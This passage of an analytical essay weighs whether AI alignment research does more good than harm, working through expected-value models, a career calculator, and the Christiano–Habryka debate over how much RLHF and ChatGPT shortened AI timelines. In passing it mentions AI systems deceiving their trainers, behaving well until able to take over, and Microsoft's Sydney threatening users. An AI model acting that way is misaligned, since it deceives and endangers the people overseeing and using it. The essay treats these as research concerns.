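Suppose a good effect has size 1 and a bad effect has size 0.3. If the project has an effect, its expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.61. The break-even chance of a good effect is 0.3/(1 + 0.3), or about 23 percent, far below the default of 70 percent. If the chance stays at 70 percent, a bad effect would have to be more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as large as a good one to make the expected value negative.

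The 97.3 percent chance of having no effect doesn't change the break-even point, because it shrinks the benefit and the harm by the same factor. A forum user complained that $8 billion ought to buy more than a 3 percent chance of success. A developer answered that money alone may not solve the technical problems, and that getting companies to adopt a solution could be just as hard. The developer also thought it plausible that the project should have a somewhat higher chance of having an effect and a lower chance that the effect is good. Only the lower chance of a good effect would move the project closer to break-even. Even if that chance were 50 percent, the expected value given an effect would still be positive, at 0.35.

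If the model draws its inputs independently, the chance of a good effect and the relative size of a backfire alone determine the sign of the expected value, so making the future population a million times larger would not change it.

A companion analysis of 12 imaginary $100 million projects used the same structure. In its riskiest cases, an effect had a 45 percent chance of being bad, and a backfire was between a tenth as large as a success and equally large. At those odds, the expected value would be negative only if a backfire were more than 1.22 times as large as a success. Every project therefore had a positive expected value before the simulation began, and the analyst listed this among the assumptions that favor spending on existential risk.

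The 70 percent in the 2023 model is the overall chance that an effect is good, which users have to calculate from their credences in different threat models. Suppose someone has 80 percent credence in a threat model under which 85 percent of effects would be good, and 20 percent in a rival under which 10 percent would be. Their overall chance of a good effect is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 10, or 70 percent. That chance falls to the break-even level of 23 percent when their credence in the first threat model falls to about 17 percent.

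The model also leaves out non-extinction outcomes that are just as bad. If a project helped a dictator take permanent control, the model would count only the resulting deaths as harm.

The developers told users to put "very little trust" in the default settings. They had hoped to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion but couldn't agree on the values. When a critic objected that many users would rely on the defaults anyway, a developer called the criticism fair. The value of 0.61 therefore comes from placeholder settings and isn't anyone's considered estimate of alignment research.

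### When the model's sign flips

When the 2023 model includes a long future, its average result can be positive in one batch of 150,000 runs and negative in the next. A programmer who had worked on the model guessed that a project might have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. A batch would then contain only one or two runs in which the project mattered, and if the project backfired in one of those runs and the future was very populous, that run would make the average negative. Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilizes after billions of runs.

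These flips are sampling noise. They do not show that benefit and harm nearly cancel, because here the two are far apart, at 0.7 and 0.09. Anyone who wants only the sign can calculate it from the settings without a simulation.

A correlation between inputs is more serious, because more runs won't remove it. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity colonizes space quickly, their expected value could become massively negative. For example, suppose a tenth of possible futures are vast and worth 1,000 times as much as the others. An effect has a 20 percent chance of being good in a vast future and a 75.6 percent chance in an ordinary one, which is still 70 percent overall. But the vast futures account for nearly all the value, and the chance of a good effect in them is below the break-even level of 23 percent. If success in an ordinary future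 is worth 1, the expected value given an effect is −3.4. Without the correlation it would be about +62.

### Why risk-averse weightings turn the result negative

The 2023 model also gives risk-adjusted results for users who are averse to risk. When one user ran it on the AI megaproject, the average was 154 DALYs per $1,000, but the risk-adjusted results ranged from −56 to 154, and the user described nearly all of them as negative.

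The reason is that these weightings penalize making no difference or making things worse. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* describes aversion to these outcomes as one of several kinds of risk aversion. One method for representing it ranks the possible differences a project could make from worst to best and gives extra weight to the worst. An existential risk project makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, or causes one that wouldn't have.

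Suppose a project has the reported default chances, a success cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10, and a backfire, 30 percent as large, raises it to 23. In 100,000 runs, the project would avert about 189 catastrophes and cause about 24, so the plain expected value is a net 165 averted. It would make no difference in the other 99.8 percent of runs, which is in line with the user's report of more than 99.6 percent.

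A simple way to make the calculation risk-averse is to square the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome. This removes almost all the weight from a small chance of great success and roughly doubles the weight of a small chance of disaster. The chance of averting a catastrophe is 0.189 percent, and its square is 0.00036 percent, so the 189 averted catastrophes count as 0.4. The chance of not causing a catastrophe is 99.976 percent, and its square is 99.951 percent, so the 24 caused catastrophes count as about 49. The weighted value is −48.

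Someone who squares chances would need at least a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain, while a risk-neutral person would need only a 1 percent chance. Replacing the square with a smaller power gives the milder versions of this aversion in the table.

| Smallest acceptable chance of saving 1,000 people instead of a certain 10 | Weighted value of the project, in catastrophes averted per 100,000 runs |
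|---|---|
| 1% (risk-neutral) | +165 |
| 3% | −5 |
| 5% | −31 |
| 10% | −48 |

These figures are for the invented project, but Rethink Priorities reports a similar pattern. Under this method, someone who demands a 3 percent chance would reject every existential risk project in the study. One of the model's developers chose 5 percent as a reasonable level for moderate aversion, partly based on a Twitter poll.

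Under this kind of risk aversion, a low chance of having any effect can itself turn a project's value from positive to negative, which can't happen for a risk-neutral person. If the same project were certain to have an effect, and that effect always decided whether a catastrophe happened, its weighted value could easily be positive.

Other weightings give different answers. A second method values reductions in the probability of catastrophe even if no catastrophe is averted, but gives extra weight to the least favorable estimates of how the project changes that probability. Rethink Priorities finds that, under this method, projects with a high chance of having an effect and a low chance of backfiring still have positive value, while riskier projects become worse than doing nothing as the extra weight increases.

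Someone averse to the worst states of the world, whoever causes them, can value existential risk work more than a risk-neutral person does. The project in the example raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 percent to 80.16 percent. Squaring those chances to reflect the aversion gives 64 percent and 64.26 percent, so the project counts as averting 264 catastrophes per 100,000 runs instead of 165.

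Someone who rejects the project because it might cause a catastrophe is choosing a world with a 20 percent risk over one with a 19.84 percent risk, which is hard to defend if what matters is whether people survive. *Better difference-making views* objects more broadly that almost any action could backfire, including in ways nobody has foreseen, so risk aversion about the difference one makes plausibly favors doing nothing in general. The negative results are therefore good evidence about what a particular attitude to risk implies, but they don't show that AI safety projects raise the risk of catastrophe.

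Rethink Priorities has since introduced a newer model and a tool called the Donor Compass, which cover attitudes to risk and uncertainty about AI. Rethink Priorities currently uses the model to evaluate funds rather than specific interventions, so a donor can't use it to check whether the value of a single alignment project is positive or negative.

### The student's career calculator

The student who published the 2026 calculator was choosing between AI safety research and starting a company to donate the profits. The calculator estimates how much a person would have to give to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to do as much good as one additional early-career safety researcher. It multiplies a chain of factors:

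| Factor | Default |
|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Reduction in that risk per doubling of all safety research | 5% |
| The new researcher's output | 1.7 of about 15,000 researcher-years |
| Share of the work nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell | $4,000 |

The student tried to keep these defaults modest. The 0.75 percent lies between two estimates in a 2023 report on a forecasting tournament, 0.38 percent from people with strong forecasting records and 3 percent from specialists. The career lasts only 3.6 years, from graduation in 2029 until about 2033, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in the calculator's default forecast. A new researcher is also less productive than an experienced one, so those 3.6 years count as 1.7. The 90 billion people include future generations, discounted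 for the chance that something else wipes them out or that humanity recovers from the AI catastrophe. The 30 percent is a judgment call.

With these defaults, the career is worth $13.6 million in GiveWell donations. The calculator then discounts the donations, because AGI might soon end poverty anyway or kill the people the donations saved. On average a donation keeps about 74 percent of its value, so matching the career would take $18.4 million, or $5.1 million a year over 3.6 years.

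The student reports that lowering the chance of catastrophe to 0.38 percent cuts the annual figure to about $2.5 million, as expected if the factors are multiplied together. The student also reports that lowering the risk reduction per doubling from 5 percent to 3 percent cuts it to $1 million, but three fifths of $5.1 million is about $3 million. Even with both changes, the answer should be about $1.5 million. Either the spreadsheet contains a further link between the inputs or the reported $1 million is wrong.

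The total of $13.6 million is also hard to reproduce. If one researcher adds 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000, and each doubling of researcher-years cuts the risk by 5 percent, the other defaults give about $7 million. The published total is close to the value of crediting the researcher with an equal share of the effect of three whole doublings. That would credit a newcomer with the field's average achievement, although early work in a field probably accomplishes more than the same amount of work added later.

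A forum commenter had made this criticism of the calculator's predecessor, a 2022 table showing the value of an AI safety career under different opinions. The table's figures came from dividing the whole field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. The commenter pointed out that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would, and suggested assuming instead that each doubling of effort reduces risk by a fixed percentage. The 2026 calculator takes its 5 percent from the low end of the commenter's range.

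### Why the calculator can't give a negative answer

None of these problems affects the sign. The calculator's result has the form

value = P × r × s × c × N × v

where P is the chance of catastrophe, r is the reduction in risk from research, s is the researcher's share of it, c is the share nobody else would have done, N is the number of people at stake, and v is the dollar value of saving each one. P, s and c are probabilities or shares, while N and v are amounts, so none of them can be negative. The only factor that could sensibly have a minus sign is r, and the calculator treats it as a reduction. The most pessimistic user possible can only drive the value to zero.

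The student's list of reasons to reject AI safety work has the same gap. It includes a lower risk of catastrophe, useless research, an easily replaced researcher, and a fragile civilization that would probably be destroyed by something else. Each of these makes the product smaller, but none makes it negative. Someone could reject the work just by believing that it is more likely to do harm than good, and that the harm would be at least as large as the good. The student is therefore wrong to conclude that rejecting it would require several confident beliefs at once.

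One commenter on the calculator thought the whole difficulty was doing more good than harm. The commenter argued that AI work is very unlikely to have no effect, because even worthless research takes attention away from better work.

The text accompanying the 2022 table does discuss harm. After a commenter listed ways in which safety research could backfire, such as giving decision-makers a false sense of safety or spreading dangerous information, the author acknowledged that the harms might outweigh the benefits, but argued that they would have to be very large to do so, given what is at stake in human extinction. This argument works for ordinary costs, such as salaries, but fails if the harm is itself a higher risk of extinction, because the same 90 billion people, or however many one counts, then appear in both the benefit and harm terms.

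### Adding a harm term

Another commenter told the student that the model's biggest omission was the possibility that safety research is harmful on balance. The student suggested fixing this by assuming a 90 percent chance that research cuts the risk by 10 percent per doubling and a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk by 10 percent per doubling.

The expected reduction is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8 percent per doubling, and the break-even chance that research helps is 50 percent. If the harm is three times as large, the expected reduction is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30, or 6 percent, and the break-even chance is 30/(10 + 30), or 75 percent.

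| Chance that research helps | Expected risk reduction per doubling, harm equal to benefit | Expected risk reduction per doubling, harm three times the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 6% |
| 75% | 5% | 0% |
| 70% | 4% | −2% |
| 50% | 0% | −10% |

The student's fix would make a safety career look better because it also doubles the benefit. It raises the expected reduction from the original default of 5 percent to 8 percent, which would increase the annual figure from $5.1 million to about $8.2 million. With a benefit and a harm of 5 percent each, the expected reduction would be 4 percent and the annual figure about $4.1 million.

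The table also shows how much depends on the size of the harm. The Rethink Priorities model's 70 percent chance of a good effect comfortably supports safety work if a backfire is 30 percent as large as a success. If a backfire is three times as large as a success, the average researcher, with the same 70 percent chance, does net harm equivalent to about $2 million a year.

Two refinements raise the break-even point further. Percentage changes compound, so three doublings at 10 percent each cut the risk by 27 percent if research helps but raise it by 33 percent if research does harm. Over all three doublings, the break-even chance is 55 percent instead of 50, or 82 percent instead of 75 with the tripled harm. The student's fix also uses the same starting risk whether research helps or backfires. If AI were twice as dangerous under the threat model in which research backfires, an equal percentage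 would do twice the damage, and the break-even chance for a single doubling would rise from 50 to 67 percent.

The commenter was unsure about the fix and thought a new parameter mattered less than a theory. They thought people probably shouldn't start a career in AI safety unless they can explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid doing the same. The commenter believed that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell, and that theoretical work would have been a better choice. With less confidence, they added that experiments on current models might crowd out work on more advanced systems.

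Such a theory could identify research worth doing even if safety research is harmful on average. Suppose safety research as a whole has a 70 percent chance of helping and the harm is three times the benefit, so that the expected result is the −2 percent in the table. Suppose also that a theory divides the research into two equally common types, one with a 95 percent chance of helping and the other with a 45 percent chance. The expected reduction is 8 percent for the first type and −12 percent for the second. The average is still −2 percent, but someone who can tell the types apart can choose a very valuable career working on the first. Adjusting the average for the whole field would not reveal that opportunity.

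A theory can affect the result only if the calculator has an input that can represent it. In the calculator as published, someone who became certain that a type of research had brought dangerous AI closer could enter that belief only as a zero.

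## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the weeks it may have cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known alignment research that may have brought dangerous AI closer. It trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People pick the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good example answers.

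OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. TIME names Paul Christiano as one of the method's principal architects. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and left at the start of 2021, almost two years before the release. In January 2023 he defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). The argument in the comments there produced some rare estimates, in weeks, of how much time may have been lost because of alignment research.

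### What Christiano expected from the research

Christiano writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He thought it could work, but expected simple versions to run into trouble because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and because a system might behave well until it could take over. He wanted researchers to work on those problems, and thought they would first need a basic method for learning from human judgments.

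Two of the more ambitious proposals build directly on RLHF. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the result. In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help people evaluate tasks that are too hard for them to evaluate alone. Christiano also thought researchers would learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it.

Most of the benefit Christiano claimed therefore depends on RLHF leading to methods that work on more powerful systems. He accepted that if the whole approach is impractical, most of the benefit isn't real, and that this would be a strong argument against the research. But he didn't think anyone had shown that the approach is impractical. Almost all the arguments for failure apply to systems above human level, and it isn't clear how far above. He also thought existing arguments could not justify a probability of 90 percent,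 rather than 50, that AI systems will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. This is the closest the post comes to giving a credence, and it covers only one way the approach could fail.

He thought the harm was small for several reasons. RLHF was not yet important to AI companies' revenue, and imitation worked nearly as well. Safety researchers were also a small group who weren't trying to speed up AI, so their accidental contribution should be a small part of total progress. In a much later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

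Christiano also doubted that withholding RLHF would gain much time. He thought people would underestimate AI systems for longer, then catch up quickly once they noticed their mistake. In this overhang argument, slow progress now leaves easy improvements for someone to make later, when sudden jumps are more dangerous. He also thought most effective safety work would happen once systems were close to posing a risk, which makes time later more valuable than time now.

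### The argument over ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of that effect to RLHF, and later put its share at 50 percent or more. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020.

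Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and made it much easier to try than GPT-3, which was mainly a tool for developers. People also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He argued that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have noticed the progress eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He accepted that someone could reasonably call the release very destructive, but not that they could reasonably credit it with bringing in $10 billion that would otherwise never have arrived.

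Habryka disagreed about supervised training as a substitute for RLHF. He thought good supervised data would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over what the model said. Companies care about that control because earlier chatbots embarrassed their owners with offensive remarks.

Christiano then asked how much money went into AI in total. Habryka estimated $200 to $500 billion for 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this varied by about half from year to year, and that the success of particular products explained half of the variation, or $50 to $125 billion. He thought ChatGPT could plausibly account for $10 billion of that, which is 8 to 20 percent.

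This removed much of the disagreement. Christiano had not realized that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and said he would probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. (Another commenter thought the major companies were investing only about $50 billion between them. If so, an extra $10 billion would be a 20 percent increase, or else the $10 billion was too high.)

They still had to convert the money into a change in timelines, the expected time until AI systems powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe exist. Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 percent more investment would bring artificial general intelligence one or two weeks closer, or less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought the release of ChatGPT had probably shortened timelines by one to four weeks.

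Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted was aimed more directly at general intelligence than most AI spending, and so shortened timelines three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. Christiano said he hadn't thought about the question much, and Habryka described his multiplier as very uncertain.

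These figures are for the release of ChatGPT, and the research on RLHF can account for only part of them. If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, its share is 4 to 8 weeks, or less if someone else would have developed it anyway. Christiano's estimate for his own research is still a few days.

The estimate of time lost also depends on what counts as part of the RLHF project. Christiano thought the stronger case for harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train large language models at all. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, justified building larger models partly on the grounds that it would help alignment research. Amodei's colleague Geoffrey Irving recalled that the team had struggled to make models follow instructions and decided to make the models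 stronger. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this strategy. If the larger models count as part of the RLHF project, the time lost was probably more than a few days.

### A harm that falls under every threat model

Lost time does the same harm whether or not RLHF helps with alignment. Governments have less time to write laws, and everyone has less time to prepare for the misuse of AI by criminals or dictators.

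Let w be the number of weeks lost, c the cost of each week, g the benefit if the method helps alignment, and p the credence that it does. The expected value is pg − wc, so

break-even credence = wc / g

Neither side estimated g. As an invented example, suppose that the method, if it helps, does as much good as 20 extra weeks of preparation. The value of a week then cancels, and the break-even credence is w/20.

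| Estimate | Weeks lost | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own research, about four days | 0.6 | 3% |
| ChatGPT release, Christiano | 1 to 4, midpoint 2.5 | 5% to 20%, midpoint 12.5% |
| Half of the ChatGPT release, Habryka | 4 to 8, midpoint 6 | 20% to 40%, midpoint 30% |
| ChatGPT release, Habryka | 8 to 16, midpoint 12 | 40% to 80%, midpoint 60% |

A person with 40 percent credence expects a benefit of 8 weeks. If the research lost 2.5 weeks, the expected net gain is 5.5 weeks, and if it lost 12, the expected net loss is 4 weeks. But the 12-week figure attributes to the research everything OpenAI did to make ChatGPT popular. A loss of 6 weeks, which is based on Habryka's own estimate, still leaves the same person with an expected net gain of 2 weeks.

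Christiano and Habryka disagreed about w, RLHF's share of it, and what others would have done. They gave no number for g or p, which matter just as much. A loss of 12 weeks breaks even at a credence of 24 percent if g is 50 weeks, but no credence can justify that loss if g is only 10 weeks.

If the harm from each lost week, c, varies, it needs its own estimate. Christiano argued in his footnote that a week lost in 2018 did little harm because few people were working to reduce AI risk then. It would have done more harm if some alignment research has to be done in sequence and takes many years. A lost week may also do more harm if RLHF fails, because researchers then need the time to find something else. If it does twice as much harm in that case, the break-even credence rises from 12.5 to 22 percent for a loss of 2.5 weeks, and from 60 to 75 percent for a loss of 12 weeks.

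Slower progress later may offset some of the time lost to RLHF. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Christiano guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, faster progress later would cancel half to two thirds of the delay. If speeding up works the same way, only 4 to 6 of Habryka's 12 weeks are a lasting loss, and the break-even credence falls to between 20 and 30 percent. Making the same deduction from Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would count this effect twice if his estimate already allows for it.

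Ngo rejects this kind of reasoning. AI progress builds on earlier progress, so he expects an early push to compound. He also points out that safety researchers have used overhangs to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness. If they speed up every input, nothing is left to slow progress later. Many of them now take seriously the possibility that AI will rapidly improve its own software without more hardware, in which case using up hardware early would not prevent a sudden jump. Ngo's criticism is convincing against anyone who assumes lost time will come back without saying what will slow progress later.

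Christiano also told Patel that if faster AI were bad only because it left less time for alignment research, alignment research could never do more harm than good. That is a good reason not to abandon alignment research as a whole to buy time for it, but it doesn't justify every project. A project that shortens timelines by 12 weeks and contributes one week's worth of alignment progress leaves the field worse off. Christiano thought the case for harm was stronger if other preparations, such as new policies, were also making the world safer. He still thought alignment work would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover before it sped up AI by a year.

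If RLHF doesn't help, it might also do harm by hiding a model's bad behavior without removing the cause, so developers feel safe when they shouldn't. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study their problems, and that developers would otherwise hide the same problems with cruder fixes. Someone who isn't persuaded can add a harm H that applies only if the method doesn't help. If H is 5 weeks, the break-even credence for a loss of 2.5 weeks rises from 12.5 percent to 7.5/25, or 30 percent.

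### Whether others would have done the work anyway

Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. As evidence, he cited John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, and said Schulman would have done "this or something else equally good." Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if Christiano had argued that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka would have been more convinced by RLHF teams that Christiano had not influenced.

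A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that the work either made no difference, because others would have done it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. He was right on both points. If others would have produced RLHF a year later, the research brought a year's worth of both benefit and harm.

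The possibility that others would have done the research anyway, like a chance of failure, changes the break-even credence only if it reduces the benefit and the loss by different fractions. Suppose the research is responsible for only a quarter of a 12-week loss, because companies would have developed RLHF for their products anyway. Suppose it is also responsible for three quarters of a 20-week benefit, because only safety researchers would have started early. The loss is then 3 weeks, the benefit is 15 weeks, and the break-even credence is 20 percent. With the fractions reversed, the loss is 9 weeks and the benefit is 5, so no credence is high enough to break even.

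Christiano said that he and his colleagues worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that companies would have adopted it once it did, which would make most of the harm unavoidable. But he also said that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected debate to show interesting results on a small version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of roughly 100. Researchers could have waited for better models and for someone else to develop RLHF, so the early start may have gained them little.

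Ngo also raises the problem that the people most likely to have done the work instead were themselves alignment researchers. Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind and led its work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, while former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Suppose three such groups could each have developed RLHF. If one group declines, the others still do it, so no group's work makes a difference on its own, but the weeks are saved if all three decline. The calculation should then use the weeks lost and the benefit gained from all three groups' work together, and Ngo recommends deciding as if choosing for a much wider group than oneself.

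Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later said he had expected Sparrow's approach to fail because it seemed too easy. Ngo also quotes him as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This is some evidence against Christiano, because the leader of a major competitor had not seen the method as an obvious next step. But Hassabis was one person, and a team at his company used the method anyway.

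### What later evidence can settle

The disagreement about supervised training is the easiest part to test. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot called Sydney that insulted and threatened users. Habryka took Sydney as evidence that the best alternative to RLHF couldn't produce a product companies could sell. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was another forum user's guess. One commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

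Ngo finds Christiano's arguments suspect, partly because of Sydney and partly because of InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained with RLHF before ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo thinks the GPT-3 model had already had supervised training, which would make the comparison directly relevant. He also mentions AI researcher Beth Barnes's caveat that the result is probably inflated because OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the people who rated it.

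Users disagreed about how much RLHF had added when they compared two other OpenAI models, an earlier one with supervised training and a later one with RLHF. Christiano described the improvement as real but modest. The supervised model also depended on human feedback, because it had learned from answers that people had rated highly. Some commenters thought its training should count as a form of reinforcement learning. The size of RLHF's contribution therefore depends partly on what counts as RLHF.

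A better experiment would train copies of one model with each method, spend the same amount on both, and give them to ordinary users. That could show how much RLHF adds to a product, but not what Google and Microsoft would have done in 2023 without ChatGPT. The later spread of RLHF also cannot show that other companies would have found it on their own, because ChatGPT had already demonstrated its value to all of them.

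Evidence about the benefit is mixed. Ngo says that the "next thing" RLHF was meant to enable, a principled way for people to check the work of more capable AI systems, has mostly not arrived. If he is right, the main benefit Christiano hoped for has not yet appeared, and anyone who shared that hope should lower their p or their g. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. It is hard to tell how much of that improvement is due to RLHF, since it is one of several methods in current use that Lambert (2026) teaches in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Better behavior today also doesn't show whether RLHF will work on systems that can deceive the people rating them.

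Some people see the commercial value of RLHF as an advantage. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that methods which improve both alignment and capability are attractive because competing developers will want to use them. It gives RLHF as an early example, but concedes that RLHF probably won't scale. Wide adoption raises g if the method helps, but it also speeds up AI and may make developers more willing to release their systems.

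People still disagree about whether the work was good overall. In late 2025, Manifold's *Is RLHF good for AI safety?*, a small prediction market, gave a 40 percent chance that most users in a poll would answer yes. Ngo (2026) criticizes the researchers' reasoning much more harshly, but he doesn't claim to be confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to work out consequences on that scale. In the break-even calculation, this makes the sign of c uncertain. If an earlier start gave governments more useful time to prepare than it took away, c is negative and the lost weeks count in favor of the research.

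## Alignment research that needs many years in sequence

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how many weeks were lost because of RLHF, and the break-even credences calculated from their estimates gave every lost week the same weight. That is a poor assumption if some alignment research takes decades and has to be done in order, because at some point losing a little more time would make success impossible.

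In a toy model posted on LessWrong, aligning a powerful AI system takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 fall into four strands of 25 years each. The strands can run side by side, but each step within a strand depends on the one before, so adding people doesn't shorten a strand.

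If dangerous AI is 26 years away, strands of research that need 25 years can finish with one year to spare. If a project completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings dangerous AI two years closer, only 24 years are left for those strands, so alignment fails even though the project did nine tenths of the work.

The model's author was replying to researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than AI capabilities, perhaps by two units to one. If the two units are alignment work that can be done in parallel, and the one unit is time lost for work that must be done in sequence, the ratio doesn't matter, because a lack of parallel work was never delaying alignment.

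The evidence for long sequences comes mostly from the history of mathematics and physics. General relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, for example, seem to have needed someone to spend years reworking the basic concepts. Fields also tend to develop around slightly wrong ideas until a new generation finds better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many people join. But these hand-picked successes show only that some insights took years, and alignment may not depend on such insights.

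### What the toy model implies for the break-even credence

Turning the toy model into a break-even credence requires some invented numbers. Suppose a project adds 5 points to the chance of success if alignment needs no long sequence. If alignment does need one, there was a 30 percent chance of success, and the project destroys it by using up the spare time. Let s be a person's credence that alignment needs a long sequence. The project's expected value is then

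5(1 − s) − 30s = 5 − 35s

which is zero when s is 1/7, or about 14 percent. Someone who thinks long sequences are unlikely, at 20 percent, should still reject the project.

The result depends on how likely alignment is to succeed if it gets enough time. A pessimist might put that chance at only 2 percent. The project can then lower the chance of success by at most 2 percentage points, and the sign of its expected value reverses at a credence of 5/7, or 71 percent. The people with the most reason to object to the project are those who think alignment needs decades and would probably succeed if it got them.

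### An uncertain deadline

The sharp cutoff also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If four projects would each bring dangerous AI six months closer, any one of them alone leaves 25.5 years, which is enough, so each looks harmless when assessed on its own. All four together leave 24 years, which is too few. If one team dropped out, 24.5 years would remain, which is still too few, so each team could truthfully say that its own decision made no difference.

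This puzzle mostly disappears once the date is uncertain. Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 40 years from now. The chance of having at least 25 years is then 75 percent. If AI arrives two years sooner, the range becomes 18 to 38 years and the chance falls to 65 percent. Each project that brings AI six months closer lowers the chance by 2.5 points, whatever the other teams do, so each is responsible for a quarter of the harm.

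An uncertain date also makes the two-year project far less harmful. It now reduces the chance of having enough time by 10 percentage points. Because the chance of success with enough time is 30 percent, the project lowers the overall chance of success by 3 points instead of 30. The table shows the same calculation for other beliefs about the date.

| Years until dangerous AI | Chance of having 25 years, without the project | With the project | Loss if alignment needs 25 years | Credence in a long sequence at which the sign reverses |
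|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 26 | 100% | 0% | 30 points | 14% |
| 24 to 28 | 75% | 25% | 15 points | 25% |
| 20 to 40 | 75% | 65% | 3 points | 63% |
| 5 to 30 | 20% | 12% | 2.4 points | 68% |
| 5 to 20 | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 100% |

The 14 percent figure therefore relies on knowing the date almost exactly, and nobody knows it that well. In the last row, a 25-year sequence can't finish with or without the project, so the project does no harm by this route. The row for 5 to 30 years seems closer to the view of the model's author, whose median date was less than decades away but who expected more time in the cases where alignment succeeds. Someone with that belief should still count a loss, because losing years does harm in the less likely futures where there would otherwise have been enough time.

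The shape of the uncertainty also affects which research looks dangerous. The author suggested that unusual research has a small chance of shortening timelines a lot, while mainstream research is more likely to shorten them a little. For example, mainstream research might be certain to shorten timelines by one year, while unusual research might have a 5 percent chance of shortening them by 20. If the date is exactly 26 years away, the mainstream research is harmless and the unusual research has a 5 percent chance of leaving too little time. If the date is between 20 and 40 years away, the mainstream research lowers the chance of having enough time by 5 percentage points and the unusual research lowers it by 3.75, so the mainstream research is slightly worse.

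A project can also shorten the sequence. The author was more favorable to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and pursue them, because it advances the slow part of the work. Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 20 and 40 years from now, and such a project brings it one year closer but cuts the sequence from 25 years to 23. The chance of finishing in time rises from 75 to 80 percent. That chance depends on how much time is left to spare, so evaluating a project requires an estimate of how much it shortens the remaining work as well as a forecast of how many weeks are lost.

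### Objections to the split between parallel and sequential work

One commenter on the toy model objected that the split assumes someone is assigning researchers to problems well. In practice nobody knows in advance which strand is important, and parallel work may reveal it. Without its results, a researcher could spend 25 years on the wrong strand. If small experiments exposed the mistake in year two, they would save more sequential time than they took.

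The same commenter noted that the examples of slow progress come from theory, and that engineering is much easier to speed up by adding people, as happened in wartime. A defender of the model answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers could help once someone has found the right framework. This reply is reasonable if safety requires a full theory, but another commenter thought a practical craft might be good enough for AI at around human level, which could then help align later systems. The craft would then only have to stay ahead of the systems people are building.

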